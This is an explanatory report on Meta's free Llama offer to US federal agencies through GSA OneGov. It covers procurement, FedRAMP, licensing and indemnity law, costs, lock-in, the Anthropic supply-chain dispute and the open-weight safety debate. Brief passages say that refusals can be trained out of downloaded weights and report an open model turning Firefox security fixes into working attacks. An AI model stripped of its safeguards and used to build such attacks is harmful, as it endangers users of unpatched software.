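# Meta's free Llama offer to US federal agencies through GSA OneGov

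## Federal AI purchasing and Llama before September 2025

On September 22, 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced that OneGov, its program of government-wide technology deals, now included Llama, Meta's family of downloadable AI models. GSA (2025) acknowledged that the deal was unusual because Meta already gave the models away. According to Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government*, this is also why the deal involved no procurement negotiation.

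### GSA, the Schedule and OneGov

GSA manages federal real estate and buys goods and services for other agencies. Its main purchasing tool is the Multiple Award Schedule ("the Schedule"), which GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* defines as a long-term, government-wide contract for commercial products and services. A company negotiates prices and terms with GSA once, and agencies can then order under that contract without repeating most of the negotiation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) reported that negotiating for AI tools would ordinarily take each agency months. Sales through the Schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to GSA.

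Under the Schedule, agencies still bought separately, and they had historically bought software from resellers, firms that stand between the software's maker and the government. GSA launched OneGov on April 29, 2025 to change both practices. GSA (2025) said the government would deal directly with software makers and bargain as a single customer for standard terms, clearer prices and better security. GSA already had two examples, a government-wide agreement with Microsoft and a temporary 71% cut in the price of Google Workspace, Google's office software. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025) interprets the launch as GSA's first step in carrying out Executive Order 14271, an April order from President Trump that favored commercial products in federal contracts. An order of March 20 had also directed agencies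 to consolidate their purchasing.

Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported that GSA had launched OneGov without a strategy document and was still writing one. In its first months, OneGov was therefore more a name for a series of deals than a set of rules, which may partly explain why it could later include an arrangement with no price. By September, Grace Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk could list eleven companies with discounted OneGov offers, including Oracle, Adobe, Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow. Many of the discounts were temporary.

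### What agencies got for a dollar

The AI offers came close together in August 2025. On August 5, GSA added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the Schedule. A day later, GSA (2025) announced that any participating agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for $1 for a year. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* cites a GSA spokesperson who put the earlier Schedule price at $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 for the year, whereas under the new offer it paid $1 regardless of how many users it had.

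Anthropic matched the price on August 12. According to GSA (2025), its offer gave an agency two versions of Claude for up to a year for $1, and was open to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. On August 21, Google offered a package at $0.47 per agency, which GSA (2025) described as valid through 2026.

In each case the agency was buying access to a hosted service. An employee's question goes over a network to computers controlled by the vendor or a cloud company, where the model runs and sends back an answer. The model never leaves those computers. Much of the value lies in the services and features that come with the model. OpenAI included training for federal employees and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Anthropic promised technical support and new models as it released them. Google's package had enterprise search, image and video generation, the research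 tool NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents and security features.

A vendor that runs the AI service can also cut off an agency's access. OpenAI told FedScoop (*Meta offers Llama AI models to government for free in GSA deal*) that agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or lose access after the $1 year. Anthropic said only that it would work with the government on pricing. The $1 fee therefore looks like an introductory price, and GSA's next agreement with OpenAI, due to take effect in October 2026, charges according to use.

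### FedRAMP and authority to operate

Even when a service has a low price, two security approvals affect whether an agency can put government data into it. The approvals cover different things.

Reviewers for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assess a cloud service's servers, software and security practices as one product that many agencies might use. They set the level of approval by the sensitivity of the data. The "High" level is generally for systems in law enforcement, finance, health and emergency services, according to FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*. The Defense Department has a parallel scale of "Impact Levels" for its own clouds. FedRAMP reviews are often slow, and FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic worked around the wait by offering their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. *AI strategies and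 compliance plan*, by GSA's chief AI officer, Whitman (2025), describes a track named 20x that was meant to shorten the wait for generative AI products.

The agency that will use a system grants the authority to operate it. An agency official formally accepts the security risk of running the whole system, including the application, the computers or cloud service it runs on, its connections to agency data, and the rules on who may log in. If the system runs on a cloud service with FedRAMP authorization, the official can rely on the FedRAMP review for the part the vendor runs but must judge the rest. If the agency runs a model on its own servers, FedRAMP has no cloud service to review, so the official must judge the whole system.

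This matters for Llama because a downloaded model is only a set of files, not a cloud service or a working system. Neither approval can apply to Llama itself, only to something a cloud company or an agency has built with it.

### Weights, and the quarrel over "open source"

Those files consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, even without an internet connection, and can train it further on their own documents. Llama is an open-weight model. Meta lets people download the weights but does not release the training data. The developer of a fully open model publishes the architecture, weights, code and training data.

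Having only the weights limits an agency that wants to check a model rather than just use it. The agency can test how the model behaves, but it cannot rebuild the model or trace a bias back to the documents that caused it. The Open Source Initiative stresses this limit in its comparison of open weights with open source AI.

Both GSA and Meta described Llama as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the organization that maintains the standard definition of that term for software, has objected since Llama 2, and it has two separate complaints. One is about the license. Open source software must be available to everybody for every purpose, and in Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* the group accused Meta of confusing that with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It renewed the charge against the Llama 3 models in Open Source Initiative's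 *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that the newer licenses shut out people in the European Union. (That overstates it somewhat. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confines the European restriction to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.)

The other complaint is that Meta does not give details of its training data, which the Initiative's definition of open source AI, published in October 2024, requires. The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open source projects, had just issued its own definition, and Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Llama did not meet that one either.

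Meta replied that "there is no single open source AI definition". A company spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), argued that older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. The argument has some merit on data, since software never raised that question in the same form and the Initiative's AI definition was only days old. But it does not apply to the license, because a rule against restricting users or uses is just as clear for a model as for conventional software. The Initiative itself said that nobody needed the new definition to see that Llama failed the old one. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for Llama than "open source". On its own FAQ page, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under a "bespoke commercial license".

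### Llama inside the government before OneGov

Federal agencies had access to Llama before the GSA offer. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in November 2024 that the company was making Llama available to US agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. Clegg named fourteen partner companies and described some of the work. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Scale AI was adjusting the model for tasks such as planning operations and "identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities".

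Some of this appeared to be what Meta prohibited. Llama 3 users agree to Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which rules out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Clegg's post did not mention the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) presented the announcement as an approval that Meta had granted despite the policy, and Heise's *Meta's Llama is used for military purposes* likewise described an exception for US authorities and their partners.

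Meta did not then rewrite the rule. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, has the same ban in the same words, as the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licenses, shows. The permission for national security work is therefore not in the terms that people accept when they download the model. A government agency or contractor whose planned use is forbidden, or that is unsure whether it is, can write to Meta, which decides case by case. This arrangement matters a good deal to the armed forces but makes no difference to an office that wants to summarize public comments.

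The ban is also hard to enforce because Meta cannot see a model's inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded the weights. A few days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an older Llama model without Meta's permission. The reaction included a call in Congress for export controls. Meyer doubted that Meta had assembled so many partners in response to the story, but thought this kind of reaction was part of the company's motive.

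Civilian use followed in early 2025. In late January, federal workers received the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered deferred resignation to those opposed to the Trump administration's changes. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group under Elon Musk, tested and used Llama 2 to sort the replies at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Wired reported this based on materials it had seen, and beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers* excerpts the article. The staff ran the model locally and sent no data over the internet, according to Mezha's summary of the Wired report, *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*. If so, this was the clearest example of what downloadable weights make possible, since a small team used a free model on sensitive correspondence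 without Meta having any part in running it.

GSA took a different approach with the chatbot it gave its own employees in March 2025, using models from Anthropic, Meta and other companies through a managed service, in which an outside provider runs the models. In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an official said the agency did not want to depend on a single vendor. GSA kept the models from accessing its internal knowledge bases, logged the prompts, and did not intend the chatbot for official decisions.

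The important step for agencies with more sensitive data came in May, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) that the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 had been approved for use in its government cloud through Bedrock, the service that gives AWS customers access to AI models. The models were approved at FedRAMP High and at Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information and national security systems. AWS said it was the first cloud provider to receive these approvals for either Claude or Llama. A later AWS list of authorizations, *Amazon Bedrock models*, names ten Llama models, all from the Llama 3 generation. The approvals apply to specific models within Bedrock, so they would not cover an agency running one of those models on its own servers.

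In August GSA opened USAi, which it described as a platform where agencies could try AI models at no cost. It included models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the first day, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. GSA tested each model beforehand for unsafe output such as hate speech, accuracy in answering questions, and resistance to deliberate attack. One official said an agency that liked a model could then buy it through the normal federal marketplace. Agencies could order ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the Schedule, but there was nothing to order from Meta for Llama. An agency could download the weights and run them on its own computers, or pay a company such as Amazon to run them.

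## The September 2025 arrangement and how it worked

### What GSA and Meta announced

GSA and Meta announced the arrangement on September 22 in statements that share much of their wording. GSA said the initiative would make Llama "more accessible" to every department and agency and spare them from negotiating individually. Since there was no price to negotiate, GSA had done what both called "backend work", verifying that Llama "meets federal requirements" and providing consistent access across the government.

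According to The American Bazaar's summary of Reuters' reporting, GSA would add Llama to its list of approved AI tools, with an assurance that it met the government's security and legal standards. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, suggested using it to speed up contract reviews or solve IT problems. Washington Technology's *Meta offers agencies access to its open source AI models* likewise described the deal as access to models that were already public, plus an assurance about federal requirements. On that reading, the assurance was most of what the arrangement added, so its value depends on what GSA checked.

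GSA did not say which Llama models it had checked, name the requirements, or publish any results. By September 2025 "Llama" covered several generations and many sizes, from models that run on a laptop to ones that need a rack of specialized chips. The phrase "federal requirements" could refer to whether Meta's license is compatible with federal law, the security of the downloaded files, the White House memoranda on AI that both announcements cite, or the safety and accuracy tests that GSA ran on models for its USAi platform. It could hardly mean FedRAMP authorization, which cannot apply to Llama itself.

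Neither party gave an end date, and FedScoop reported that it was unclear how long the offer would last. The missing end date matters less than it would for ChatGPT, because an agency that has downloaded Llama's weights keeps its copy. Neither party promised hosting, training or technical support. By contrast, the deal GSA announced three days later with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed training programs, help with secure integration and an upgrade path to versions aligned with FedRAMP (GSA, 2025).

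No agreement between GSA and Meta, and no record of the verification, appears to be public. Agencies may have seen more, since GSA's *OneGov IT* refers buyers to a sheet, restricted to government users, with the details of each OneGov agreement. An official who must accept the risk of a particular system needs to know which version GSA tested and how, but the announcements don't include this information.

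The announcements also differ slightly on cost. Meta's opening summary said agencies could build and deploy AI applications "for free", but later in the announcement Meta wrote "at a lower cost", as GSA did. "At a lower cost" is accurate, because only the weights are free and an agency must still pay for computers and staff.

### From an order or a download to a working system

GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") is a guide for agencies that want a hosted service. The agency defines the task, chooses an offer and usually contacts a reseller. OneGov settles the price and standard terms in advance, but GSA says buyers must still follow the ordinary ordering rules, which include getting quotes and documenting the choice. The agency's security staff then check the service's FedRAMP status and, where they can, build on an authority to operate that another agency has granted.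 Next, the agency creates accounts, tries the service with a small group and sends its data to the vendor's system. GSA advises setting usage limits because the bill can grow quickly.

An agency that downloads Llama first chooses a version, which largely determines the equipment it needs. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the smaller models run on the chips in ordinary PCs, while the larger ones have to be split across several processors to respond quickly. An employee accepts Meta's license and downloads the files. The agency must then supply the computers, install software to run the model, connect the model to the documents it needs, and control who can log in. It tests the system on its own work, and an official decides whether to accept the risk of using it.

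Agency staff must also fix security flaws in the surrounding software and decide when to replace the model. Meta doesn't keep every version available. For example, it has withdrawn the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from its download page and directs users to Llama 3.3 instead. An agency with a copy of the older model can keep using it, but another agency that wants to reproduce the system may have to get the files elsewhere or repeat the tests on the newer model.

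| Step | Hosted service | Llama on an agency's own computers | What GSA's work could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose a vendor's offer | Choose a version and size | Little, as GSA named no versions |
| Terms | Order under a negotiated contract | Accept Meta's license | Legal review, if GSA did one and shared it |
| Computers | Vendor supplies them | Agency supplies them | Nothing |
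| Security and testing | FedRAMP covers the vendor's part; agency checks the rest | Agency checks everything | Some model tests, if GSA shared results for the same version |
| Authority to operate | Agency may build on another agency's approval | Agency official judges the whole system | Some of the evidence, but not the decision |
| Maintenance | Vendor maintains the service | Agency maintains the system | Nothing |

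The savings would therefore come from other agencies reusing work that GSA did once. That could be worthwhile, since dozens of legal offices would otherwise read the same license and as many technical teams would run similar tests, but the most laborious steps would remain. The promise to eliminate individual negotiations also matters less here than in the other OneGov deals, because an agency downloading Llama has nothing to negotiate with Meta unless its lawyers object to the license.

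### Llama run by a cloud company

An agency can avoid much of this work by paying a cloud company to run Llama. Meta names Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle among the hosts. The weights are still free, but the host charges for running them and may add its own terms. The agency orders through a cloud contract, often one it already has, and sends its data to the host, and Meta does not receive it.

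For the agency, using Llama through a host is much closer to buying ChatGPT than to downloading a model. The host operates and maintains the computers, and FedRAMP can cover its part of the system. But the agency gives up some of the "full control over data processing and storage" that GSA and Meta both advertised.

This route did not depend on the September arrangement. Amazon had obtained its approvals for sensitive government data four months earlier, though only for Llama 3 models. Other OneGov deals may also have done more to lower the cost of hosted Llama. GSA's listed offers include 20% off use of Microsoft's Azure cloud, 20% off Google's own cloud services, and up to $1 billion in Amazon credits shared among civilian agencies. To the extent that these discounts apply to AI hosting, they reduce what agencies pay, which the arrangement with Meta could not do.

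### What the license asks of an agency

Meta's license applies whether an agency downloads Llama or rents it. Anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). A person accepting for an employer must have legal authority to bind it. The terms discussed here are the same in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) apart from the version number, so choosing an older model would not avoid them.

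Under its license, Meta provides the Llama models "as is", disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether Llama is appropriate. It also excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages. These terms are common for free software, but they mean that Meta makes no promise to match GSA's assurance about federal requirements. If the model did not meet a requirement, the agency would have no claim against Meta under the license.

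The license also has naming rules. An agency that offers the public a service containing Llama must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a related page or in the documentation. Under Meta's guidance, a mention in a footnote or on the last page of a long article would not be enough. If the agency uses Llama to train or improve another model and then distributes that model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". A tool that stays inside one office probably triggers neither rule, as both apply only to what a user distributes or makes available. Some agencies may dislike having to put a company's brand on a public chatbot or other government service.

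Meta can terminate the license if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The license also ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property. Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but an agency that kept using one after termination would be unlicensed.

A breach could be easy to overlook because the license incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure as well as for military purposes. Meta gives the example of an electric company, which could not use Llama to help manage a city's grid. Federal agencies run dams, power lines and air traffic control, so some of them would need Meta's permission for uses close to their main work.

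The remaining terms are harder to reconcile with federal practice. California law governs the license, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. The user must also "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against any third party's claim arising from the user's use or distribution of Llama. If an agency's chatbot reproduced a copyrighted text and the copyright owner sued Meta, the agency would have to cover Meta's losses under this clause, and the license sets no upper limit. The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that the indemnity clause was still in a Llama license on October 4, 2026.

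### The Anti-Deficiency Act

A federal agency generally cannot accept the risk of an unlimited indemnity, though a private company might. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials from committing the government to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress appropriates it. Because the eventual cost of an unlimited indemnity is unknown, no one can be certain that the appropriation will cover it. An agency must report violations to the President and Congress. The official responsible can face discipline and, if the violation was knowing and willful, criminal penalties.

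The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied this rule to online terms in *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012). The Commerce Department had asked about two employees. One had downloaded free pictures from three websites after ticking a box to accept their terms. The other, who held a government purchase card, had subscribed to a paid video service. Both had agreed to indemnify the companies under clauses worded much like Meta's.

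The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that ticking a box to accept online terms normally counts as consent, whether or not the person has read them. An official with authority to make contracts violates the Antideficiency Act by accepting an unlimited indemnity, even though the indemnity is void and the company cannot collect. An employee without that authority does not violate the Act, because they cannot bind the government. A superior cannot fix the problem by approving the agreement afterwards, because that would probably violate the Act too.

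By this reasoning, a contracting officer who accepts the Llama license as written appears to violate the Act. An engineer who accepts it does not, but the engineer lacks the authority that Meta's license requires, so it is doubtful whether the agency has a valid license. The financial risk is small because Meta could not enforce the indemnity in either case, but the risk is greater for an official who has to sign something.

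For purchases, a 2013 rule solved this problem without making agencies renegotiate every software license. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Terms of Service and Open-Ended Indemnification* (Federal Register, 2013) requires contracting officers to put a standard clause in all contracts. If the license for a purchase contains an indemnity that would violate the Act, the clause treats it as deleted, even if an employee has clicked "I agree". The clause applies automatically to very small purchases, including those made with a government card. GSA's own version, *552.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), also strikes out terms that would violate the Act by requiring the government to pay future fees, penalties or legal costs.

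The government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and has replaced each of its parts with temporary text, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The proposed permanent rules that the SBA Office of Advocacy listed for comment by July 23, 2026, do not include the parts on commercial products and contract funding, which contain the indemnity provisions. The details of those provisions may still change.

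### Why a free download may fall outside the rule

The 2013 clause covers a product or service "acquired under this contract". An agency that downloads Llama from Meta's website has no contract to put the clause in. GSA told agencies in its guide *Federal-Compatible Terms of Service Agreements* that agreements for free products are neither government contracts nor procurements under the acquisition rules. On the plain wording, the automatic deletion therefore does not apply to a direct download.

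The Anti-Deficiency Act can still matter when a product is free because, as the Office of Legal Counsel pointed out, an indemnity can impose costs even when the service is free. Without a price, an agency loses the protection of the contract clause but still faces this risk. An agency that pays $1 for ChatGPT is therefore better protected on this point than one that pays nothing for Llama, because the $1 order comes under a contract. The same is true of an agency that rents Llama from a cloud company. The clause covers promises to indemnify "any person or entity", which is broad enough to include both Meta and the host.

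The government dealt with free tools by having companies amend their terms. Werfel (2013), in the White House budget office memorandum *Antideficiency Act Implications of Certain Online Terms of Service Agreements*, told agencies to renegotiate unlimited indemnities in social media terms or choose another product. GSA warned in accompanying guidance that software licenses often contain such indemnities too. By then, GSA and other agencies had agreed on amended terms with more than 50 companies, including Facebook (now Meta). The companies waived their indemnities for federal users and accepted terms on matters such as federal law and advertising on agency pages. Under GSA's model amendment, federal law also governed liability in place of the company's terms.

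A similar amendment would resolve most of the legal difficulty with Llama, and negotiating one would be a sensible use of GSA's "backend work". GSA said the collaboration would let agencies use Llama in line with the government's "legal requirements", but neither announcement mentions an amendment, the license texts contain no special terms for federal users, and no amendment for Llama appears to be public. GSA has also closed the program that produced the earlier amendments. The most recent dated entry in its list of *Negotiated Terms of Service Agreements* is from May 2018, almost five years before the first Llama model. Unless GSA has given agencies an amendment privately, a lawyer asked to approve a direct download would have to raise the indemnity with Meta or recommend getting Llama through a paid contract.

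## The debate over open models in government

An agency whose lawyers accept Meta's license still has to decide whether it wants an open-weight model. GSA gave four reasons for choosing one: control over sensitive data, lower cost, less reliance on closed providers, and transparency in research. Each is partly right, but most depend on who runs the model and how much the agency uses it.

### Data control

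Agencies hold tax returns, medical records and witness statements. In a critique of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, Tech Policy Press described how a breach at either company could expose government data, and how even without a breach the vendor might keep the data, reuse it or receive a subpoena for it. An agency that runs Llama on its own servers avoids these vendor risks because it can use the model on such records without sending them to any company.

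The argument works only if the agency hosts the model itself, because renting Llama means sending the records to the host. A vendor can also operate without access to its customers' data while keeping its model's weights private. For example, Anthropic offers national security users a version of its model called Claude Gov, which runs on partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no back door into the deployed model and cannot directly see how the military uses it. The military still has to trust the partners. But an agency with few security staff may also take a risk by guarding the records itself, and a cloud company that has passed a FedRAMP High review could well protect them better.

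Control over the model's behavior may be a better reason to self-host. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work out a fix with its partners and the government. With a downloaded model, the agency's own engineers could have switched to another model or retrained the one they had to answer, though retraining it without damaging its other abilities would have taken skill.

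### Cost

An agency's cost to host Llama depends first on the size of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model usually stores each parameter in two bytes, so its weights take up 140 GB of memory. Many accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, hold 80 GB, so the model needs at least two. That leaves 20 GB for the text that users are working on. At an assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, running one copy all year costs 2 × $3 × 8,760 hours, or $52,560, though a government cloud may well charge more.

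This cost hardly changes with use, whereas a hosted service charges by the user or by the amount of text. The table shows what the same money would buy from a hosted service at two prices. One is $191 per user, the old Schedule price of ChatGPT Enterprise. The other is an assumed $1 per million tokens (the words and word fragments by which vendors bill), at which a 5,000-token document costs half a cent.

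| Llama on rented accelerators | Yearly cost | Users at $191 a year | Documents a day at half a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 40 hours a week | $12,480 | 65 | 6,800 |
| One copy, all year | $52,560 | 275 | 28,800 |
| Two copies, all year | $105,120 | 550 | 57,600 |
| One copy, all year, plus one engineer at $150,000 | $202,560 | 1,060 | 111,000 |

An office that summarizes 1,000 documents a day would pay a hosted service about $1,825 a year. Running its own copy of the model would cost nearly thirty times as much, and the copy would be idle most of the time. An agency with 50,000 documents a day would pay the hosted service $91,250. Running its own copy would be cheaper if one copy could handle the load and the agency already employed someone to maintain it. If the agency had to hire an engineer, it would need about 111,000 documents a day to break even, which may be more than two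 accelerators can process. Self-hosting therefore saves money mainly for agencies with steady, heavy use and a technical team whose cost they can spread over several systems.

The per-user comparison is too favorable to Llama, because ChatGPT Enterprise includes a finished application and Llama does not. While the $1 offers lasted, no agency could have justified self-hosting as a way to save money.

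Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company can be cheaper than either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model and scores three points lower. Businesses have responded to such prices. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7% of the traffic observed by the software company Vercel in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. One company founder told Gillin that using the most capable models for every task was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". These figures come from commercial customers and newer models, so they support the case for open models in general more than for Llama.

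### Lock-in

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, made the best-known criticism of the $1 deals in a March 2026 paper. She compared the prices to loss leaders, goods that a shop sells below cost to bring in customers. A nominal price makes adoption look safe, but by the time the vendor sets a renewal price, employees have organized months of work around the product and the agency has lost much of its bargaining power. She advised agencies to secure binding renewal prices before adopting a tool, limit their pilots and keep the ability to leave.

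The dependence Tillipman describes comes mostly from habit. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman accepted that the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but said people stay because it is "such a pain to migrate". A GSA official said that by May agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. In August FedScoop found no public renewal plan for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, though all three offers were due to end on September 30. Google's reseller said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price.

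Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately, and credited OneGov with $1.6 billion in savings. Stanton and Tillipman could both be right, because one large buyer bargains better than dozens of small ones but is still in a weak position if its employees will not give up the product.

Open weights solve the pricing part of this problem. An agency with its own copy of Llama never faces a renewal price for the model, and an agency that rents Llama can move to a cheaper host without changing models. Habit is harder to avoid, because employees could become just as attached to prompts and tools built around Llama. The agency would need to rewrite and retest those if it changed models, though it could at least choose when to do so.

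### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

An agency can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to price. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department had demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

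Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier. Trump accused the company of trying to force its terms of service on the military, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert a system. Officials later argued that they could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

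The courts have split. The California judge blocked the government-wide ban early on, and it was still blocked in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department could choose any vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

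Anthropic then lost a case over a separate designation under a different law when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems under a March order with a 180-day limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and no ruling appears to be public.

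Open weights would not have protected agencies from the president's order to stop using Claude. A president could give the same order about Llama, and it would cover copies on agencies' own servers. Open weights protect agencies when a vendor withdraws its product, but here the government made the decision to stop.

Open models would have done more to address the fear that Katsas described, because a developer cannot alter a copy that already sits on a government server, though it could have hidden a flaw in the model before release. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two bans on uses of Claude Gov, and Meta cannot enforce its ban on military use of Llama either. The main practical benefit would have been a fallback, since an agency with a tested Llama system could have moved some work to it while looking for a replacement for Claude.

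### Transparency and safety

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter supporting open weights. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signers on August 2, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon signed. Google and OpenAI joined after publication, but Anthropic had not signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison saw the letter as an attempt to prevent federal limits on open models. Many of the signers sell chips, computing or software to people who use those models.

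The signers argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot notice, whereas many independent researchers can test an open model and help repair it. They compare open models to open source software, which the military and federal researchers already use.

Open weights are only partly comparable to open source code. A programmer can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Researchers who have the weights can still study a model's internal workings and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, which a hosted service may not allow. This supports GSA's claim about reproducible research. Access to the weights does not clarify a model's origins, however, and Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

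The safety objection is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. Developers also can't monitor a downloaded copy for misuse, close the user's account or withdraw the model, as the vendor of a hosted model can. The letter's signers concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

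How serious this is depends on what the model can do, and open models are now capable enough for it to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. The signers respond that attackers already have advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability.

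Much of this argument doesn't apply to a federal agency's decision to use Llama. Anyone could already download the model, so the danger of misuse bears on Meta's decision to release it. For an agency, the more ordinary problem is fixing flaws. No vendor can take away an agency's copy of Llama, but a flawed copy stays in use until the agency replaces it, whereas the vendor of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

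Agencies also cannot count on the White House to check open models for them. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework that lets the government examine an advanced model for 30 days before its release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Tech Brew suggested that open models were probably left out because a safety review means little when anyone can remove the safeguards. That reason seems weak, since a review before release is the government's last chance to influence an open model.

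Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the exemption may favor American companies' foreign competitors, because the best open models are largely Chinese. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still secret in September. Llama would probably fall outside the framework even if it were closed, because the review is for the most advanced systems. An agency using Llama has to rely on GSA's tests or its own.

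### Capability

Open-weight models are slightly behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures exclude unreleased models, so the real gap is probably larger.

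These figures describe the newest open models, so they are of little use for judging Llama. Raschka put Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024. But a downloaded copy does not improve, and by the same method that model was more than two and a half years behind in December 2026. An agency that wants to stay close to the frontier with open models has to keep replacing them and repeating its tests and approvals.

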